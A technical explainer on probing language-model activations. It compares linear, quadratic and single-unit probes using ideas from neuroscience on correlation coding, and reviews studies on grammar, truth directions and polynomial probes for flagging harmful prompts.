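Neuroscientists have made related comparisons with Ising models, which give each pattern of spikes a probability based on one term for each neuron and one for each pair. Latham and Roudi review four studies in which a model of this general type depended on the stimulus. In one study of ten retinal cells, only the single-neuron terms depended on the stimulus, and adding fixed pair terms gave about a 10% improvement in predicting when cells would stay silent. Another study allowed the pair terms to vary with the stimulus too, but they barely did.

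Real activations aren't exactly Gaussian, and hidden neurons after a ReLU are often zero. The accuracy of each readout on new inputs is still meaningful, but the more flexible model may fit badly and do worse than the simpler one. We can instead train quadratic probes directly, first on the original activations and then on altered ones. To alter them, we standardise the activations within each class, transform them linearly so that every class has the correlation matrix R, and restore the original means and variances. If the quadratic probe still beats a linear probe on the altered activations, its advantage doesn't require changes in pairwise correlation. The transformation also mixes the units, so it can change their individual distributions when the activations aren't Gaussian.

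### The answer depends on the coordinates

These comparisons all take the units as given. As with the counts for stimuli A and B, we can replace the two Gaussian units of a pure correlation code, with variances of 1 and a correlation ρ that changes at a rate ρ′, with their scaled sum and difference:

u = (r₁ + r₂)/√2 and v = (r₁ − r₂)/√2

The new units have variances 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ and are uncorrelated for every value of ρ. A Gaussian unit whose variance V changes at a rate V′ has Fisher information ½(V′/V)², so

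J_u = ½ρ′²/(1 + ρ)² and J_v = ½ρ′²/(1 − ρ)²

Their sum is ρ′²(1 + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²)², which is all the information in the original pair. Scoring u and v separately therefore misses none of it, as long as the scores take variance into account.

The control readout, which uses one correlation matrix, also depends on the coordinates. With u and v as the units, stimuli A and B differ only in variance, and this readout reaches 80%. Whether correlations change with the input therefore depends on which units are used. But the best possible linear or quadratic probe does equally well after any invertible linear change of coordinates. A linear probe can be thought of as a single unit along a well-chosen axis.

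If two classes each have a covariance matrix with an inverse, a change of coordinates can remove the correlations from both. We first transform the units so that class A has variances of 1 and no correlations. Rotating the axes preserves this, so we can line them up with the directions in which class B varies most and least, which removes class B's correlations too. If the activations are Gaussian, the new units are also independent within each class, and naive Bayes is the best possible classifier.

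Pairwise measurements are still necessary, because we need both full covariance matrices to find the new axes. The measurements are now used for choosing the coordinates rather than for scoring.

The method generally fails with three or more classes. A change of coordinates for N units has N² parameters, but N of them only rescale the new units, which leaves N(N − 1) for removing correlations. Each class has N(N − 1)/2 correlations to remove, one for each pair of units, so two classes use up all the remaining parameters.

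For example, suppose we add a class C to A and B, in which r₁ has variance 1, r₂ has variance 4, and the two are uncorrelated. Only the axes u and v, up to order and scale, remove the correlations from both A and B. But in class C, u and v each have variance 2.5 and their covariance is −1.5, so their correlation is −0.6. No choice of axes therefore removes the correlations from all three classes.

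The same set of axes can remove the correlations between units in many classes if the units are all mixtures of the same uncorrelated sources and the classes differ only in how strongly each source varies. Unmixing the sources gives these axes.

For residual-stream coordinates, one can repeat the single-unit analysis after randomly rotating the axes. If the best unit's score falls sharply, the original axes line up with the property better than random ones do. If the score hardly changes, the gap between single-unit and linear probes probably exists because it is hard to read a layer along arbitrary axes.

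### How much data the comparison needs

A covariance matrix for N units has N(N + 1)/2 free entries. A residual stream with 768 coordinates therefore has 295,296 per class, and one with 5,120 has about 13.1 million. A researcher can run a network on far more inputs than an experimenter can show to an animal, but labelled inputs may be scarce, and tokens from the same document aren't independent samples.

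Too little data can make the class means look further apart than they are. Suppose that we have T inputs from each of two classes, a measured difference in means Δμ, and a measured average covariance S. Kanitscheider and colleagues' bias-corrected estimate of the separation between the classes is

Δμᵀ S⁻¹ Δμ × (2T − N − 3)/(2T − 2) − 2N/T

The correction assumes Gaussian activations, and it can be large. For two classes with identical activation distributions, 768 units, and 1,000 inputs per class, the uncorrected separation averages about 2.5, which would imply that a linear probe could reach 79% accuracy. With 100,000 inputs per class, it averages about 0.015, which would imply 52%.

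Kanitscheider and colleagues also measured how much a decoder tested on new trials underestimates the information. In their simulations of 50 neurons, a linear decoder needed about 25 times as many trials as neurons to recover 90% of the information. With 250 trials per stimulus, the corrected estimate had an error of about 11%, while the decoder had an error of 24% and needed 1,000 trials to do as well. In recordings from 52 units in a macaque's visual cortex, the decoder's results on training and test trials still differed after 900 trials by 9% to 95% of the final estimate, depending on the stimuli.

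Kanitscheider and colleagues don't know whether a similar correction is possible for the full Fisher information, which includes the covariance term. The practical alternative is a nonlinear decoder, which is even harder to train on limited data.

Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, warn that estimating mutual information directly from observed frequencies almost always causes serious bias. Sorting 1,000 activations into ten bins gives an average estimate of about 0.0065 bits for a unit that carries no information about a two-valued property. This error is negligible for one unit, but summed over 768 such units it comes to about 5 bits, although there is at most 1 bit of information to find about the property.

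Choosing the best unit creates a different bias. If 768 uninformative units make independent errors on 200 test inputs, the best of them will get about 61% right by chance. Choosing the unit on one set of inputs and scoring it on another removes this bias.

Searching one pair of units at a time for correlations that differ between classes is even riskier. With 768 units, there are 294,528 pairs. Even if two classes have identical correlations, about 14,700 pairs will appear to differ at the usual 5% significance level, however many inputs we use. We can avoid counting these chance differences as evidence by combining many pairs in one probe and testing it on new inputs.

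Mutual information is harder to measure for several units together than for one because the number of possible joint responses grows exponentially with the number of units. *A toolbox for the fast information analysis of multiple-site LFP, EEG* describes how shuffling can reduce the bias from limited data. The method estimates the effect of removing correlations in two ways that would agree given unlimited data but have different biases when data is limited, and it uses the difference to cancel much of the error. This helps with small groups of units but doesn't make it practical to measure the joint distribution of hundreds.

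### Regularisation and smaller spaces

Regularisation makes an estimate more stable by pulling it towards something simpler. One common method mixes the measured covariance matrix with its diagonal, which shrinks every correlation. This usually makes the matrix invertible even when there are fewer inputs than units, but it also moves the readout towards one that ignores correlations. With slopes (1, 0) and a true correlation of 0.6, halving the assumed correlation reduces the extracted information from 1.56 to 1.37, and assuming no correlation reduces it to 1.

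Shrinking each class's covariance towards the average of all the classes instead preserves correlations that all classes share. It weakens the differences in covariance between classes, so a quadratic readout becomes more like a linear one. Heavy regularisation of either kind can hide the effect that the series of readouts is meant to measure. A researcher can use validation data to choose the regularisation strength separately for each readout, then test whether the procedure detects a known change in correlation in artificial activations.

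Another option is to reduce the number of dimensions. In *Targeted dimensionality reduction enables reliable estimation of neural population coding accuracy*, Heller and David (2022) simulated 100 neurons to see which features of the covariance were easy to estimate. Estimates for individual pairs were unreliable. But when a few patterns of shared activity accounted for much of the variation, about 50 trials were enough to find the direction of the largest pattern quite accurately. When the noise was independent and about equally strong in every neuron, there was no dominant direction and the estimate was poor.

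Their method keeps the direction that separates the class means and the main directions of shared noise, then decodes from those alone. This works well for linear readouts, which benefit from accounting for strong shared noise. It works less well for finding information in changing correlations, because that information may lie in the directions where the activations vary least. In the pair above with ρ = 0.6, u has four times the variance of v, but keeping only u would discard 94% of the information.

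Using a random subset of units also reduces the number of covariances, but correlations that barely matter in a small group can matter a lot in a large one. Repeating the comparison with increasingly large subsets can show whether the gap between readouts is still growing, but not what would happen beyond the largest subset.

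## How much of the missing information does a linear probe over all units recover?

A linear probe can recover the information that correlation shaping adds, as long as its weights take the correlations into account. It can't read correlation coding. As in the shared-covariance readout, the squared terms cancel if two classes have Gaussian activations with the same covariance matrix Σ. This leaves a weighted sum of the activations. Its weights are the difference between the class means, μ₁ and μ₀, multiplied by the inverse covariance:

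w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Fisher's linear discriminant uses the inverse covariance to put less weight on combinations of units that vary a lot within a class and more weight on combinations that vary little. If the classes have different covariances, it uses their average.

For example, suppose two units each have a variance of 1. The first unit's mean differs by 2 between the classes, and the second unit's mean is the same in both.

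| Correlation in each class | First unit alone | Linear probe | Quadratic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 and +0.8 | 84% | 95% | 95% |
| +0.8 and −0.8 | 84% | 84% | 89% |

When the correlation is +0.8 in both classes, subtracting 0.8 times the second unit from the first removes 64% of the first unit's variance within a class. When the correlation changes sign between classes, the same subtraction reduces the variance in one class and increases it in the other. The average correlation is zero, and logistic regression gives the second unit no weight. Only a quadratic probe can use the change in sign. Single-unit scores are identical in the two rows, so they can't show whether a linear probe would help.

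### Linear probes that ignore correlations

Some linear probes leave out the inverse covariance. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses mass-mean probing, which takes the difference between the class means as the weights. In the first row of the table, this method would put all its weight on the first unit and stay at 84%. But it needs little data. The study fits each probe to 1,600 sentences, which would be too few to invert the covariance matrix of a layer with 4,096 coordinates.

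In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested both versions on the activations of LLaMA-2 language models reading true and false statements. They included the inverse covariance only when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements. This is sensible because nuisance correlations depend on the mix of inputs. If the correlation of +0.8 in the example disappeared in a new dataset, the accuracy of the probe that subtracts the second unit would fall from 95% to 78%, below that of the first unit alone.

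Logistic regression usually falls between Fisher's discriminant and the plain difference in means. Marks and Tegmark prove that with unlimited data and equal class covariances, it finds the same direction as Fisher's discriminant. With a strong penalty on squared weights, the usual form of regularisation, its direction approaches the difference in means. Linear probes in different studies may therefore differ in how much of the information carried by correlations they can recover.

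### Why a large weight can fall on an uninformative unit

A probe's weights are unreliable scores for its individual units, though researchers often use them that way. In one example from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), unit 1 averages +1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while unit 2 averages zero in both. Within each class, their variances are 1.02 and 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. The best weights are in the ratio 1 to 2, so unit 2 gets twice the weight of unit 1 even though it carries no information about the class by itself.

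As in the shared-noise code, unit 2 gets weight because it cancels noise. The best accuracy is about 93% with unit 1 alone and about 99% with both units. Unit 2's weight is twice as large as unit 1's partly because unit 2 has a smaller spread. If we first rescaled both units to a variance of 1 within each class, unit 2's weight would be 77% of unit 1's.

The opposite mistake is also possible, as with the earlier pair of units with slopes of 1 and 0.5. At a correlation of 0.5, the second unit's best weight is zero, although the unit carries information. At a correlation of 0.9, the weight is negative, although the unit's mean rises with the property.

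Haufe and colleagues propose multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix to get what they call an activation pattern. For weights of 1 and 2, this gives 1.02 − 0.60 = 0.42 for unit 1 and −0.30 + 0.30 = 0 for unit 2, correctly showing that only unit 1 changes with the class. For Fisher's discriminant, the multiplication undoes the inverse covariance and returns the difference in means. Single-unit comparisons are therefore a good guide to which units' averages depend on a property, even when they underestimate how much information the whole layer carries about it.

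In real data, noise cancelling can have a small effect on weights. *Noise correlations in the human brain and their impact on pattern classification* reports brain scans of 17 people looking at categories such as faces and scenes. Face-selective locations that shared more noise with scene-selective ones tended to get larger weights in a face classifier, but the average rank correlation between shared noise and weight was only 0.045.

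The direction that classifies best may also differ from the one that most affects the network's output. Marks and Tegmark added probe directions to the activations of false statements and measured how far this moved the model towards labelling them true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, with probes trained on statements about cities, the mean-difference direction scored 0.77 and the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13, although the two kinds of probe had classified the test statements about equally well.

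### How few units are enough?

A small group of units can support a useful linear probe in current language models. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied six models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. They inserted, deleted or shuffled words in sentences from newspapers and books to make ungrammatical versions. They trained probes to distinguish the original sentences from the altered ones using the activations at the last token, then tested the probes on separate sets of sentences written or judged by people.

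To find out how concentrated the information was, they joined the activations from every layer into one list of roughly 33,000 to 150,000 residual-stream coordinates. They fitted a probe with a lasso penalty, which sets most weights to exactly zero, then retrained a probe on the coordinates with nonzero weights. Probes worked well with 0.01% of the list, or about ten coordinates. Random subsets of the same size also did better than chance, but the selected coordinates did clearly better, especially when the subsets were smallest.

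This is strong evidence that a probe doesn't need thousands of units, but weaker evidence for unit-by-unit probing, because the lasso selects coordinates jointly. It can include a coordinate just because that coordinate cancels noise in another, and leave out an informative one that repeats what the others provide.

The random subsets also suggest redundancy. Wang and colleagues measure performance as the chance that a probe ranks a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one. Suppose that 13 random coordinates scored only 0.55, where chance is 0.50. If nuisance variation were independent across coordinates, a full layer of 4,096 similar coordinates would score about 0.99. Probes on the best full layers actually scored 0.71 to 0.79 on BLiMP, the largest English test set. Differences between the training sentences and BLiMP may explain part of the shortfall, but shared nuisance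 variation would also produce it. In that case, adding up single-unit scores would greatly exaggerate the total.

Information was similarly concentrated in earlier models, though in more units. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) ranked all 9,984 units of the BERT language model by their weights in a regularised linear probe. A probe using the top 400 identified parts of speech with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 96.0% using all 9,984. Labelling each word's grammatical role in its sentence, a more complex task, took 1,500 units to match the full probe's 92%. The smaller probes were also less able to memorise arbitrary labels for words, so their accuracy is better evidence of the information in the activations.

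Durrani and colleagues also set all but 20% of the coordinates to zero without retraining the probe. On parts of speech, accuracy was 90% when they kept the top-ranked coordinates and 28% when they kept random ones. On grammatical roles, the figures were 75% and 71%, which suggests that this information is spread widely. These figures understate what a retrained probe could extract from the same coordinates, because the weights were fitted for the full set. A coordinate that cancelled noise in another one adds noise when the other is set to zero.

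*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used sparse probes limited to a maximum number of hidden neurons, and varied that limit from 1 to 256. It probed for more than 100 properties in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On average, the probes needed fewer neurons in larger models, but the trend varied. Some properties acquired a dedicated neuron as models grew, while others split into finer properties with separate neurons.

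Accuracy can jump between k = 1 and k = 3 for several reasons. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a probe for athletes might combine separate neurons for different sports. It could also combine neurons that each respond to many unrelated things. Neither explanation requires the correlations between neurons to change with the property.

To save computation, their sparse probing method first discards all but the neurons with the largest differences in mean activation. This would exclude a neuron like unit 2 in Haufe and colleagues' example, so the method may underestimate what the best group of k neurons can do.

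### The case for single neurons

The best argument for studying individual units comes from hidden neurons, because the nonlinearity fixes their axes. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that seemed to respond to one broad context, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. Setting one French neuron to zero in a 70-million-parameter model raised the model's prediction loss on French text by 8% on average and barely changed its loss on other text. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

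In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of components that account for a particular behaviour. Many researchers had assumed that hidden neurons were too entangled for this, and had trained sparse autoencoders to re-express activations as a longer list with few active entries. Arora and colleagues argue that the earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because the usual baseline was the output of each MLP, after the layer has mixed its hidden neurons back into the residual stream.

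Researchers tested whether Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". They scored each hidden neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between a singular and a plural subject by an estimate of how strongly the neuron affects the answer. They kept the highest-scoring neurons and fixed the others at their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. Circuits built from hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs, and with the best scoring method they were as small as those built from sparse autoencoders.

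Arora and colleagues asked the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Changing one neuron's activation switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. Using neurons avoids the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders, which only approximate the original activations.

These results show that some behaviours depend on a small fraction of a model's hidden neurons. The behaviour survives when all the other neurons are fixed, so it doesn't depend on correlations among them. But the 200 neurons still vary together, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would work without those correlations, or how well separate scores would predict the verb. Arora and colleagues note that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

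### More features than units

A feature is a property of the input, such as being a question or mentioning a dog. A network that represents more features than it has units can't have a dedicated unit for each one. In superposition, features share units, and each feature has its own direction in the space of activations.

Suppose two units represent three features. Feature 1 adds (1, 0) to the activations, feature 2 adds (−0.5, 0.87), and feature 3 adds (−0.5, −0.87), so the directions are 120 degrees apart. If at most two features are present at once, a linear probe can detect each one. For example, a probe for feature 2 with weights −0.5 and 0.87 outputs at least 0.5 when the feature is present and at most 0 when it is absent. Unit 2 alone can't detect feature 2 reliably, because its activation is 0 both when feature 1 occurs alone and when features 2 and 3 occur together. If all three features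 are present, their contributions cancel and the linear probe fails too.

Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in the early layers of real models. Three hidden neurons in one layer each responded to the phrase "social security", but also to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. The unrelated phrases differed from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers tested.

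Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate how far this can go. They assume that the activations are a sum over m features,

r = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where zⱼ is the strength of feature j and aⱼ is its direction, and that at most k features are active at once. They ask how many units are needed to recover every feature to within a small error ε. About k² log m units are enough if each feature has a linear probe, and at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. A nonlinear decoder needs only about k log(m/k).

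Ignoring constant factors, these formulas give about 1,400 units for linear probes and 120 for a nonlinear decoder when ten of a million features are active at once. With 100 active, they give about 140,000 and 900. The number of units depends much more on how many features are active at once than on the total number of features.

The k² comes from interference. Two random directions in a space of d units typically overlap by about 1/√d. If k features are active, their overlaps with a given probe could all have the same sign and add up. To keep the total below ε, each overlap must be below about ε/k, so d must grow as k². The logarithm accounts for the largest overlap among all pairs of features. The nonlinear decoder avoids this quadratic growth by finding the set of feature strengths with the smallest total size that reproduces the activations exactly.

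A feature's probe doesn't have to point in the feature's own direction. If a cat feature adds (1, 0) and a happiness feature adds (0.6, 0.8), a probe with weights of 1 and −0.75 measures the cat feature perfectly. Unit 2 doesn't respond to cats, but its negative weight cancels the effect of happiness. Garg and colleagues prove that allowing probes to point in other directions doesn't remove the k² requirement, apart from the factor of log k. Adding a threshold and a nonlinear function to each probe's output doesn't help much either.

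It is tempting to read the gap between k² and k as information hidden in correlations, but it doesn't have to be. Suppose that the features vary independently and we probe for feature i. The covariance of the activations at a fixed value of that feature is then

Cov(r | zᵢ) = Σⱼ Var(zⱼ) aⱼaⱼᵀ, summed over every j except i

The value of zᵢ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the correlations don't change with the feature. Superposition creates nuisance correlations because each of the other features moves several units together, but these correlations are fixed, and Fisher's discriminant already accounts for them. The nonlinear decoder gains by using the fact that few features are active at once. This is a property of the whole pattern of activations, so a quadratic probe, which uses pairs of units, may capture little of that gain.

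A feature can change the correlations between units if it affects how much other features vary. For example, features for drug names and doses probably vary more in medical text than in sports reports, so the units that carry them would covary more in medical text. Garg and colleagues' bounds don't measure how common this is. They also require every feature to be recoverable from every allowed input, whereas a probing study usually measures average accuracy on one property, which may need fewer units.

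The calculation also assumes that features add linearly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that some features are approximately linear, but almost certainly not all are. In some small networks, for instance, activations of different sizes along the same direction represent different things. A linear probe can miss such information even when there is only one unit, and so no correlation between units.

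### When classes vary in the same directions

With many classes, how well a linear readout works depends on how the variation in one class lines up with the variation in the others. Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung (2022) calculate this effect in *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability*. They treat the activations for each class as a cloud with a centre and axes along which it spreads. They then calculate the capacity, which is the largest number of classes per unit that a single linear boundary can separate when the classes are divided into two groups at random.

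In their simplest case, every cloud is a sphere of radius R whose centre is a distance R₀ from the origin. The centres have a correlation ψ with each other, and the corresponding axes of different classes have a correlation λ. If the boundary only has to separate the groups, with no extra margin, the other quantities affect capacity only through the ratio

R√(1 − λ) / (R₀√(1 − ψ))

Capacity is higher when the spheres' radius is smaller relative to their centres' distance from the origin. Raising the correlation between axes, λ, from 0 to 0.75 is equivalent to halving every sphere's radius, while raising the correlation between centres, ψ, by the same amount is equivalent to halving every centre's distance from the origin. Capacity rises to two classes per unit, the value for single points, as the axes become fully correlated, and falls to zero as the centres do.

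These correlations are between classes, not between units as in the earlier examples, but the two are related. If all classes spread along the same axes by the same amount, they have the same covariance matrix between units, and a linear readout can ignore those axes for every class at once. If each class spreads along its own axes, the covariance changes with the class, and no single set of weights can remove all the variation. The two-unit table at the start shows the same pattern. A fixed correlation raised the linear probe to 95%, while a correlation that changed sign left it at 84%.

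Wakhloo and colleagues applied their formula to the activations of ResNet50, an image network trained on the ImageNet photographs without labels. The formula's results closely matched the capacity they found by direct simulation. An earlier method, which removes only the main patterns of correlation between the class centres, substantially overestimated capacity in the later layers. Correlations therefore affect how much a linear readout can separate in a trained network. However, this comparison combines the effects of centres and axes, and it doesn't measure how much a quadratic readout would add.

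## When do probes that read pairs of units find more?

A quadratic probe can beat a linear one for several reasons. The correlations between units may change with the property, which is the case of interest here. The units' variances may change instead, and some single-unit scores can detect that. The quadratic probe may also have more freedom to fit the data, or it may itself compute the property from simpler ones that a linear probe can read. Most published comparisons don't fully separate these explanations.

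### One Gaussian for each class

In an early large study, *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) aimed to find out which units matter, using a probe that can also read input-dependent correlations. They fitted a separate Gaussian distribution, with its own mean and full covariance matrix, to the activations for each value of a grammatical property, such as past or present for tense. This probe is the class-specific covariance readout from the earlier series, except that it also accounts for how common each value is.

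The probes use Gaussians for speed. Picking the best 50 of 768 units one at a time would normally mean training more than 37,000 probes, one for each candidate set. A Gaussian needs to be fitted only once. To get the probe for a smaller set of units, the researcher deletes the other units' entries from the mean and their rows and columns from the covariance matrix.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied this to words in 36 languages, using sentences that linguists had labelled for properties such as number, gender, case and tense. They compared the final layer of multilingual BERT, whose vector for a word depends on the sentence, with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector. On average, adding more coordinates brought little improvement after about 35 of BERT's 768 residual-stream coordinates, or after about 10 of fastText's.

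As with the lasso, the 35 coordinates aren't necessarily the ones that score best separately. The search adds whichever coordinate helps most alongside those already chosen, and this can be one whose correlation with another coordinate changes with tense. The main results show that a small group of coordinates is enough. They don't show whether changing correlations contributed, because they compare BERT with fastText rather than comparing this probe with one that uses the same correlations for every class.

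### Why the Gaussian probe fell behind

Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues compared the Gaussian probe with a new linear one in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022). They trained the linear probe on many random subsets of BERT's coordinates, setting the others to zero, so that one set of weights would work reasonably well for any subset. They tested both probes on 29 combinations of language and property, using 100 random subsets of each size.

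| Coordinates | Gaussian accuracy | Linear accuracy | Gaussian information | Linear information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 66% | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 80% | 73% | −1.20 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 84% | 78% | −3.97 | 0.31 |
| 250 | 88% | 86% | −61.7 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 88% | 92% | −414 | 0.69 |
| All 768 | 87% | 93% | −1,067 | 0.71 |

The last two columns give the estimated mutual information as a fraction of the property's entropy. Unlike true mutual information, the estimate can be negative and can fall when we add coordinates, because it depends on the probabilities that the probe assigns to the right answers.

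Suppose a probe for a balanced yes-or-no property is right 90% of the time. The estimate still depends on the probabilities the probe assigns. If it always assigns 90% to its answer, the estimate is 0.53. If it is almost certain every time, and gives the right answer a probability of one in a thousand when it is wrong, the estimate is about zero. If that probability is one in a million, the estimate is about −1.

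Stańczak and colleagues attribute the Gaussian probe's failure to this kind of overconfidence, which arises because some coordinates aren't Gaussian-distributed. Limited data probably makes it worse, since the study kept values with as few as 20 examples, far too few to estimate a full covariance matrix for 768 coordinates. If the probe underestimates the variance along some direction, a new word that deviates slightly in that direction gets a near-zero likelihood under the correct class.

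The Gaussian probe was still more accurate with up to 250 coordinates. Stańczak and colleagues suggest that its curved boundaries explain its good performance on small subsets, but its weights could also explain it. Deleting rows and columns gives the Gaussian probe new weights suited to each subset, while the linear probe uses the same weights for all of them. For six of the 29 combinations, the researchers also retrained a probe for every subset. With 50 coordinates, this raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, a bigger gain than the Gaussian probe's seven-point lead across all 29. The lead may therefore have little to do with covariances that change between classes.

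Another test replaced the linear probe with a small neural network. The information estimate rose from 0.35 to 0.43 with 100 coordinates, and from 0.74 to 0.80 with 500. A second hidden layer made almost no difference. Nonlinear probes can therefore extract somewhat more about grammar from BERT. But this gain is at best an indirect sign of changing correlations, because a hidden layer can use far more than pairs of units.

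### Polynomial probes for harmful requests

More recent work uses quadratic terms to monitor language models for harmful requests. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, average a model's residual-stream activations over all the tokens in a prompt, which gives one vector z. Their truncated polynomial classifier begins with a linear probe and adds terms of higher degree. Up to the second degree, its score is

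s = w₀ + wᵀz + Σᵣ λᵣ(uᵣᵀz)²

Each uᵣ defines a weighted sum of the coordinates. The classifier squares that sum, multiplies it by λᵣ, and adds up 64 such terms. Expanding the squares gives each product zᵢzⱼ a weight of 2Σᵣλᵣuᵢᵣuⱼᵣ and each square zᵢ² a weight of Σᵣλᵣuᵢᵣ². This form needs far fewer parameters than a separate weight for every pair. The classifier multiplies the coordinates after averaging them over tokens, so the products don't measure whether two coordinates rise and fall together from token to token.

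Oldfield and colleagues fit the linear probe first, then freeze it and fit the second-degree terms, and so on up to the fifth degree. A user can stop at any degree to save computation, or compute the higher-degree terms only for prompts that the lower-degree terms don't classify confidently.

The probes were trained on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, and tested on about 1,700 others. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts that a probe flags with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

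| Model | Linear | Second-degree only | Small neural network | Fifth-degree polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The full polynomial beats the linear probe by between 0.04 and 1.35 points. Oldfield and colleagues also report gains of up to 10% for particular kinds of harm. On a different layer of Gemma, the polynomial was almost 10 percentage points more accurate on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts about stereotypes and discrimination. Across all prompts at that layer, F1 rose from 86.86 to 88.50. Chance is more likely to have contributed to the category gains, because each category contains only some of the test prompts and these gains were picked out as the largest.

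Both category results use the fifth-degree polynomial, so they don't show what pairs alone add. The "second-degree only" probe, which comes closer to isolating their effect, gained 1.54 points on Llama and lost 0.66 on Qwen. But it has no linear term, and every squared sum pushes its score in the same direction, so it is weaker than a general quadratic probe.

The small neural networks control for flexibility. For Gemma, the network and the polynomial each had about 1.4 million parameters, compared with 5,377 for the linear probe. On gpt-oss-20b, the network gained 1.16 points and the polynomial gained 1.35, so another flexible probe of the same size could achieve much of the improvement. This control can't show whether changing correlations contributed to the gain, because a neural network can use them too.

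The results on new data are mixed. For Qwen, the polynomial raised F1 from 95.77 to 97.62 on prompts held back from the training collection, but almost all of that gain disappeared on the test set, probably because the polynomial had learned something specific to the training prompts. But when Oldfield and colleagues applied the Gemma probes to ToxicChat, a separate collection of user prompts, F1 was 46 for the linear probe, 53 for a neural network and 58 for the polynomial. So at least some of the benefit of nonlinear probes carries over to other data.

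Researchers can also use the polynomial to calculate how much each pair of coordinates contributed to a decision. For a request for instructions to make a nuclear bomb, Gemma's total score up to the second degree was 18.11, and even the strongest pairs added only about 0.005 each. A product of two units can contribute even when the correlation between them is fixed, as in the earlier example where only the variances changed.

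Oldfield and colleagues don't report testing squares separately from products, or retraining the quadratic probe after giving every class the same correlation matrix.

PolySAE, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, uses pairs in a different way. An ordinary sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation vector by adding up the directions of the active features. PolySAE also adds terms for pairs of features that are active together. If two features have strengths z₁ and z₂, the simplest such model is

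r = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₁z₂b

A linear probe can detect the combination if b points in a direction of its own, because the pair of features then changes the mean activations. So two features can interact without changing the correlation between units, and detecting the interaction doesn't always require a quadratic probe.

### Why stable probes are polynomials

One theoretical argument for quadratic probes starts from the idea that a network's axes are arbitrary. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove that if two models give identical output scores for every input, then under standard conditions their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear change of coordinates, plus a constant shift if the output layer has biases. If a certain type of probe can read a property from one model, the same type should then be able to read it from the other.

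They also require probes to be shallow, meaning that every probe's score is a weighted sum of functions from the same finite set. Apart from the trivial set whose only probe always outputs zero, the only sets of probes that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to a fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 gives quadratic ones.

A single unit x shows why. If we rescale and shift x, its square becomes

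(ax + b)² = a²x² + 2abx + b²

This is still a weighted sum of x², x and 1. The ReLU function fails the test because each shift moves its bend to a new place, and weighted sums of a finite set of functions can't produce a bend at every possible place. The exponential eˣ also fails. Shifting it only multiplies it by a constant, but rescaling it produces e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on, none of which is a weighted sum of the others.

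With two units, rotating the axes by 45 degrees can turn x² into ½(x + y)², which contains the product xy. A set of probes that is stable under rotation and includes squares must therefore include products too. This is why the split between variances and correlations depends on the choice of axes.

The theorem depends on this definition of "shallow". A neural network with a fixed number of hidden units is also stable in the everyday sense, because its first layer can compensate for any change of coordinates. The theorem doesn't cover it because adding two such networks generally gives a larger one. Lee and Kondor prove the symmetry only for the final layer and note that middle layers may have different symmetries.

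### Matching a subject to a verb

Lee and Kondor tested their ideas on subject–verb agreement in three small Pythia language models. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties such as number, tense and part of speech. For each subject–verb pair, they collected both words' scores on all 30 probes, then trained another probe on these 60 scores to predict whether the words agreed in number.

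The best version was a linear probe plus one product of two weighted sums. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the chance that a probe ranks a random agreeing pair above a random mismatched one. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of ranking score.

| Model size | Scores: linear | Scores: one product | Scores: full quadratic | Activations: linear | Activations: bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
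| 70 million | 0.733 | 0.901 | 0.819 | 0.677 | 0.703 |
| 160 million | 0.740 | 0.930 | 0.855 | 0.639 | 0.694 |
| 410 million | 0.755 | 0.955 | 0.872 | 0.636 | 0.723 |

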